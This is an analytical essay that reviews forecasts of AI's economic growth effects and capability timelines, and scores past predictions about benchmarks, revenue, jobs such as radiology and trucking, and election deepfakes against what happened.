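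Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025. Economists expect it to fall in any case as the population ages, and they attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million jobs. The richest 10% of households held 71.2% of US wealth in 2023 and last held 80% in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

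There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% intervals, the ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, run from 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. At 45.5% participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Karger and colleagues also looked at why economists disagree about growth to 2029. Differences over what would happen within a scenario explain 16% of the total variation in the forecasts, while differences over how likely each scenario was explain only 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI and largely agree about the economics. The survey is good evidence against this, although two economists who picture the rapid scenario differently would seem to disagree about economics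 when they really disagree about AI. A similar panel in February 2026 thought the rapid scenario more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

### Is 3.5% growth plausible in the rapid scenario?

Growth of 3.5% a year would be high for the United States today, but the economy grew faster from 1951 to 1973, at about 4.1% a year, with much weaker technology. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, and firms then have about twenty years to put it to use.

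The task-based formula allows a rough check of the economists' forecasts, which put the 2050 economy 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall view. Suppose AI affects half of all tasks, a cautious figure for a world where it beats people at most of them. With labour at 57% of costs, a 25% gain requires workers to become about 88% more productive on those tasks, since 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.57 ≈ 0.25. Merali measured an 81% rise with the chatbots of 2025. The forecast therefore implies that an AI that outperforms people would raise productivity on each task only slightly more than chatbots already did. This comparison somewhat understates the gains the economists expect, because their overall view already includes some gains from AI, but those would have to be large to change the conclusion.

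Some economists expected modest growth because of an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. These would reduce growth in every scenario, so they don't explain why the rapid scenario adds so little. Others pointed to shortages of energy, chips and data centres, which take years to overcome. This is a strong reason to doubt very fast growth by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, especially if robots can work in any factory. Some expected unrest, or so many people leaving work that it would reduce output. These risks would justify a wide range of forecasts as well as a lower median.

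The best reason for the economists' 3.5% forecast is slow diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, so twenty years may not be enough for AI either. If the economists expect firms to take that long to adopt AI even when it is as cheap and reliable as a person, their forecast is consistent with the scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stayed too close to past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

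Other economists expect somewhat more growth, but not a transformation. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which is above the median economist's forecast even for the rapid scenario, but well below the 10% to 15% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested AI could produce.

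### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that economic growth could be about ten times as fast as today's. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak. They reason mainly that an economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers, so its growth depends heavily on its population. If AI could replace workers, the economy could spend part of its output on more AI workers, whose added output would pay for still more.

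They show how fast this could go with a simple model that has no technological progress at all. Let *c* be the cost in dollars of the computing equipment that does one worker's job, and *s* the share of income that the economy saves and invests. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

*c* ≤ 150,000 × *s*^(10/7).

The estimate of *c*, about $15,000, is a rough figure for how much computing the human brain does multiplied by the 2023 price of computing. At that value, the economy would need to invest about 20% of its income, a rate Western countries have often reached.

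In this model, growth falls about fivefold when the cost of an AI worker rises tenfold. At $150,000 per worker, growth would be about 6% a year, within the economists' range for the rapid scenario. Someone who thinks AI workers will be expensive to run can therefore accept the model and still reject explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI could also speed up research. Everyone can use an idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers, machines and researchers more than doubles its output. They show that if AI let investment buy the equivalent of more workers and researchers as well as more machines, growth would keep accelerating as long as λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Here β measures how much output rises when the economy adds machines and AI workers, and a β of 1 means that doubling them doubles output. The ratio λ/φ measures how well research effort turns into better technology.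 It is about 0.32 in US data, so β only has to exceed about 0.68 for growth to accelerate, even though new ideas are getting harder to find.

A separate argument for explosive growth does not require lasting acceleration. If AI took over a large share of tasks within a few years, output could jump to a much higher level. Growth would be explosive during the jump and then return to its ordinary rate.

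The strongest objections are to the assumption that AI can replace workers almost everywhere. Even a few bottleneck tasks, which still need people and limit total output however cheap other tasks become, could slow growth sharply. Land and energy could also run short, and governments could restrict AI, although Erdil and Besiroglu think restrictions would work only if countries kept them up together for a long time. Some economists in Karger's survey objected that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers.

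Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate because they are applying economic models to conditions far outside those that economists have tested. Their forecast extends fifty years beyond the survey's, so an economist could expect 2.5% growth in 2050 and still agree with them.

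### When experts expect broad automation

All of these forecasts depend on when AI will be able to do most work, and expert estimates in 2026 were decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

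The dates assume that it happens at all, so the experts' answers amount to roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The 14% chance that economists gave the rapid scenario by 2030 looks high by comparison, especially since that scenario also includes physical work. The two surveys asked different people different questions. Karger and colleagues asked which of three scenarios would fit best, so a world that fell somewhat short of the rapid one could still count as rapid.

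Other forecasts vary even more. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power point to the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap allows time for the economy to adopt the machines, but it is much longer than the two to four decades that electricity took to raise factory productivity. The wording of a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so it probably explains part of the gap.

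Experts have also been moving their dates earlier. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the same survey's estimate a year before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 53% of experts in spring 2026 thought AI would most likely be about as important by 2040 as the leading technology of a century, such as electricity, up from 38% nine months earlier. Yet about 80% of each group the institute surveyed still expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

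These dates affect how to read the economic forecasts. If the median expert is right, broad automation will only just have become possible in the late 2040s, so the 2.5% growth forecast for those years would be of little use for predicting what happens afterwards. If the markets are right, firms will have had at least ten years to use the technology by then, and a forecast of ordinary growth will need a much stronger argument that the technology spreads slowly.

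## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Many forecasts of how AI would perform on particular tests within a few years can now be checked, though longer-range ones, such as whether AI will outperform professionals by 2050, cannot yet. Most forecasters underestimated AI's performance. Superforecasters made the largest errors, and people who already expected advanced AI soon were the most accurate, although some of them overestimated AI's performance in 2025.

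### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and tried to persuade one another. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Four of these questions were about how AI would do on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems for school pupils, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

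| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast that gives an event a 10% chance isn't wrong just because the event happens. But AI beat expectations on all four questions, and even the experts, whose forecasts were better, thought each result less likely than not. These probably count as one large error rather than four separate ones, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models after 2022.

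The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Superforecasters were closer on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38. Superforecasters tend to expect less change than specialists do, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

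Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those.

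### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked its readers and followers to make forecasts about AI for 2025. The 421 respondents were an unusual group. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

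| Test | Best score given to respondents | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

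The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had already answered. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that later answers were much higher. The forecast was accurate largely because many respondents had just seen a big jump and expected more progress.

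The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because the organisers gave respondents an outdated starting point of 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% if they had started from 45%, so the outdated figure could explain about half of the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

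SWE-bench Verified is the only test in the table for which respondents' forecast was too high. Their forecast of 88% left little room for underestimation, because the many models Epoch AI has run on the test have together solved 87% of its problems.

Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that rating as having risen too, but the AI Digest had earlier said it could not settle the question because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

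*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own research. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at that time was 74.5%, and the record was still below 85% at the end of the year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described.

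That figure depends on how the authors combined their predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less important, so they averaged by category. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median gives 84%. Progress was slower than the scenario by all three measures, but the error was either modest or fairly large depending on the measure.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made similar errors. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before the o3 announcement, as she recounts on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

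### What changed in 2026

In a new set of forecasts in January 2026, Cotra guessed that AI's time horizon, which METR had measured at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, would reach 24 hours by December. The long-run trend pointed to under 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher in case progress had sped up.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her expectation for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that take a person longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the test had too few harder tasks to measure the upper limit of its ability.

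Cotra had also estimated the chances that AI would achieve ten specific feats during 2026, giving five of them about 80% and the other five about 20%. In August she scored these predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that AI was achieving the feats 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI had clearly achieved two of the ten. Claude Opus 4.7 finished a Pokémon game, and several systems got a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, which included a kind of problem that no model had solved a year earlier.

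Two other results were debatable. AI had probably made a passable interactive novel. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and Cotra counted this as meeting in spirit her prediction of a paper good enough for a top journal. When she posted about this on X, several people replied that AI agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write such a paper.

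Cotra's estimate of the speed-up depends on these arguable cases. She expected about five of the ten feats by December, and 60% of the period had passed when she scored them, so about three would have been on schedule. Counting only the clear cases gives two, and counting the arguable ones too gives four. She also had AI models do much of the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether AI had already organised a child's birthday party. Clearly, no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

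The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts, pushing them later during 2025 and then earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), after coding agents improved faster than it had expected. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* had described for a date five months later.

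The authors graded AI progress as behind the scenario's schedule early in the year and ahead of it in November, partly because they had changed the measure. Their first grading combined test scores, revenue, computing power and other figures. The second relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The November result is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence that the lead was exactly five months.

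The broadest comparison of forecasts with what happened, published in October 2026, is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months. Todd joined a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. That was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

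Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Todd also thought of progress in percentage points, but going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same gain in points each year will forecast far too low once scores begin to climb.

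Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

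### Forecasts of AI companies' revenue

Forecasters made a similar error about revenue, though revenue reflects what customers will pay for rather than what AI can do. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure again explains part of the error. Respondents saw $4.7 billion, when the true figure for late 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

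Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. In October, however, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue in September was almost $50 billion, not the nearly $70 billion the company had indicated earlier (Reuters, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026).

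Todd's comparison still holds after this correction. Anthropic passed $65 billion in annualized revenue in July, so the claim requires OpenAI to have had about $35 billion that month. That is plausible, because OpenAI's second-quarter sales of $6.7 billion come to about $27 billion a year, and Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives an estimate of $40 billion for August. Anthropic did not shrink after July. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), it reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the two companies together had at least $115 billion by September.

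The companies' accounting matters more than the correction. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, and OpenAI does not. These sales made up about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that share still holds, leaving them out would cut the September total to about $83 billion, which is below the superforecasters' figure with three months to go. The superforecasters were too low by the companies' own figures, but would have been only a few months off if cloud sales were excluded.

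At least one forecast looks too high. For December 2026, Cotra forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies. Anthropic expected to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters' sources. Adding $50 billion for OpenAI gives about $150 billion, which is above Cotra's forecast and well below Todd's.

### How the choice of forecasts affects the record

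Forecasters mostly predict results on tests, and tests consist of tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Cotra points out that such tasks are also easier for AI. Companies can train models on problems that have checkable answers, which helps explain why AI improved faster at mathematics than at planning weddings. The record on tests therefore probably overstates how much forecasters underestimated AI's abilities in general.

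The date of grading also matters. Cotra and Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 before the year was over. A forecast that is too low is proven wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline, so early scoring is biased toward finding underestimates. This weakens the claim that almost everyone was too low, though it doesn't undermine Todd's largest examples, since AI passed those forecasts by a wide margin. The AI Digest survey, which graders scored after its deadline, had both overestimates and underestimates.

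Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes prominent people's predictions look much worse. The site records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code that year. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will contain more failures than a survey would. Todd's scorecard has the opposite bias, because it mostly covers tests on which AI did very well.

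### Who was wrong, and by how much

Superforecasters made the largest errors on AI, nearly all of them underestimates. In 2022 they gave the outcomes that later occurred less than half the probability that experts did. Experts also underestimated progress, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 seem to have been wrong by almost 30 years about when AI would solve famous mathematical problems. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, did best. Their errors on tests scored in percentages ranged from 20 points too low to 7 too high. *AI 2027* described progress roughly one and a half times as fast as what happened in 2025, but by late 2026 events had caught up on the measure its authors considered most important.

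There is little good evidence that the people with the best recent forecasting records are also more reliable about the 2030s and beyond. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to beat humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting test scores than those who expected it later.

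Judging by this record, a panel's prediction about a test with checkable answers is probably too low, especially if the panel consists of superforecasters and the score has just begun to rise. In Karger and colleagues' survey, superforecasters gave the rapid scenario for 2030 a 13% chance, which may be too low for the same reason. But that scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory, and none of these scorecards shows that forecasters underestimated progress in robotics.

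## How accurate have forecasts of AI's social effects been?

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and public life have a different record from forecasts of its test scores. Several of the best-known ones warned of huge job losses or serious political harm, and much less has happened than they suggested. A few underestimated the effects. Why these forecasts were wrong matters more than how many were wrong, because today's forecasts rely on some of the same reasoning.

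### The 47% of jobs at high risk

In their 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*, Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of being taken over by computers. Many people have since quoted the estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of each occupation from a US government database, covering abilities that computers lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They trained an algorithm on the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, and used it to estimate the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a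 probability above 70%.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on occupations it had not seen, it matched their labels closely. This shows that their judgements were consistent, but not that the labels were right.

Frey and Osborne call these jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and write that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The 47% therefore measures exposure to automation. But they also encouraged people to read it as a forecast of job losses, by adding that computers were likely to replace workers in the high-risk occupations "relatively soon", starting with transport, office work and factory production. Even ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a critical article from a Washington think tank, describes their paper as estimating that 47% of jobs would probably be eliminated within 20 years. That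 would be about 65 million of the 138 million jobs in the study.

Nothing like this has happened, although jobs with high scores have done worse than others. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that employment in its mostly rich member countries grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs over about a decade from 2012. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in employment in 70 US occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by 3% on average in the high-risk group and 6% in the middle group, and grew by 8% in the low-risk group.

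Those averages weight small and large occupations equally. The number of people working as models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk group would have shrunk by about 6% too. The 70 occupations are also an unusual sample because they come from lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI.

*Will AI replace your job?* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025) found no relationship between an occupation's score and the change in its growth rate from 2003–13 to 2013–23. Both findings can be true if many high-risk occupations were already growing slowly before 2013, because they could go on lagging behind other jobs without doing any worse than before. In that case the scores were good at identifying jobs that were already lagging, but much worse at predicting where computers would cause new losses.

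Frey and Osborne's largest errors about technology were underestimates. They thought creative work would be safe for a decade or two, and gave mathematicians a 4.7% probability of automation and writers 3.8%. AI has since settled open questions in mathematics and writes passable prose. Even so, the number of employed writers rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while the number of forklift drivers and similar workers, whose jobs they had rated 93% likely to be automated, rose by 28%.

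### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10%, their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

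Hinton based his forecast on AI's rapid progress in recognising images, and this part of his argument had some merit. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them look for a single condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data the developers did not use.

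Rules and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. US public health insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Demand for radiologists' work has also grown. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

The most common explanation for why radiologists have kept their jobs is that they do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time reading them. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears because, as one reader of the Works in Progress article objected, the study counted teaching, meals, and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't perform. An ordinary radiologist may well spend most of the working day on images. If so, the rules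 and rising demand have protected the job more than its variety has.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's argument in 2016 and found it compelling at the time, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction but not to give the advice, because whether the advice is sound depends on how hospitals, insurers and patients behave. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar point in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying that the people making such predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

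Gans also thinks radiology should reassure other workers, since it looked like one of the easiest professions to automate and has survived. But few other jobs legally require a licensed person to sign off on each piece of work. Works in Progress gives the contrary example of content moderation, where machines now make 94% of decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

### Truck drivers

In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, and three partner organisations warned that driverless trucks could reduce the demand for drivers in the US and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030. Their report, *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport*, projected that the two regions would need 6.4 million drivers in 2030 without driverless trucks, and that rapid deployment would make 3.4 to 4.4 million of those jobs redundant. It also projected that fewer than 5.6 million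 people would be willing to drive, so at least 800,000 of the jobs would be vacant even without driverless trucks.

The condition in that forecast did not hold. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the US kept growing, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics had assumed it would. In October 2026 Aurora, a leading American developer, had about 30 driverless trucks on set routes such as the highway between Dallas and Houston, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*. They had covered just over 500,000 miles without a driver, about as far as five long-haul drivers travel in a year.

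Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* gives its later targets as 1,000 by the end of 2027 and 30,000 in 2030. If Aurora met the 2030 target and each truck ran day and night, doing the work of three drivers, the trucks would replace 90,000 drivers. Eliminating 3.4 million jobs by 2030 would take almost 40 companies of that size, so the forecast will almost certainly be wrong about the date.

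The delay is partly technical and partly regulatory. For example, American rules required a driver to get out and place warning triangles around a stopped truck, and regulators did not allow flashing beacons on the cab instead until autumn 2026.

### AI deception in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation the most serious global risk for the next two years, citing the many elections due in that period. Within days, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Many people reasoned that because anyone could now fake a voice or video cheaply, fakes would flood the elections and mislead voters.

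Later counts found far fewer cases. Kapoor and Narayanan, who call AI a normal technology, examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. Some Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI.

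Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content on elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections combined.

These counts include only fakes that someone noticed, leave out most private messages, and don't measure how many votes AI content changed. Even so, harm on the scale people feared would probably have left more evidence. The forecast assumed that the cost of making fakes had been limiting political deception, but people who wanted to mislead voters already had false captions and misleadingly edited videos.

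### Amodei's warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, and less than a third of that time has passed.

Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei spoke. For it to reach 10%, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

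The figures for young office workers are closer to what Amodei described. The shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in exposed jobs grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, a very large effect but still less than half. That figure would also overstate the jobs eliminated, because the shortfall partly reflects growth in other occupations.

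Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so his warning wouldn't be wrong if what he described didn't happen. Guive Assadi, a forecaster in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, gave less than a 30% chance that US unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the following five years. Someone who put the chance at 25% could honestly make both statements. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work, which softens his warning but doesn't change what he originally claimed.

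### Forecasts that expected too little

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He reasoned that the internet's growth would slow sharply because most people have nothing to say to each other. The forecast was easy to believe because computers had spread through offices for two decades with little visible effect on productivity.

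The number of internet users grew from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005. American productivity growth also roughly doubled, from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% over the following decade. Economists credit information technology with much of the increase, but it is harder to say how much came from the internet and how much from cheaper computers. Krugman later described his prediction as an attempt to be provocative, so it is poor evidence about how well economists forecast. But it does show how quickly effects can appear after a period without any, since the rise in productivity growth that would contradict him had already begun when he was writing.

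Translators are a more recent case. A US government study found that 11 occupations it considered at risk from AI grew by 13.9% on average between 2008 and 2018. Jobs for interpreters and translators grew by 49.4%. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, an article about the study, concluded that worries about automation "may have been greatly exaggerated". But Broady and colleagues found that the number of employed interpreters and translators fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024.

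The two figures are not fully comparable, because the later one excludes self-employed people, who do much of the translating, and because the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. AI translation also improved greatly between the two studies. The finding of growth to 2018 was accurate for that decade's software, but it would have been a poor guide to the next decade.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

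Most of the predictions so far were about a single job or event. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, published a broader forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which tells the story of each year up to 2026, including its politics and economy. He reviewed the results with an interviewer early in 2026 (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). The table lists the essay's main predictions about society and the economy.

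| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The fight began in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases by 2024 | It got worse |
| AI propaganda increases enormously from 2024 | It increased much less than predicted |
| Liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology by 2026 | They mostly don't |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Kokotajlo says billions already do |
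| AI assistants become useful in 2026 | They did |
| AI has not raised GDP growth by 2026 | True of productivity, less so of investment |

Collier calls the essay "frighteningly accurate", which is fair for its forecasts about the technology. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then systems that reason in steps, and then agents, and he got the timing roughly right.

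The social predictions are more mixed. Kokotajlo gives himself credit for predicting no GDP growth from AI, but much recent American growth has come from building data centres, which is an effect of AI even if the models themselves have added little. He underestimated how many people would use chatbots and overestimated what governments and parties would do with them.

Kokotajlo attributes his mistake about propaganda to extending a political trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to be using moderation to influence debate, so he expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to respond by building their own platforms. Instead, the companies pulled back, and some supported Donald Trump. He thinks he was probably wrong, but adds that the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible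 to as large as he predicted.

### Is capability forecast too low and disruption too high?

These cases and the test scores suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its social effects. If this pattern is reliable, it would be reasonable to discount any warning about disruption, including Amodei's. The pattern could come from the forecasters, from the choice of examples, or from delayed effects that have not yet appeared.

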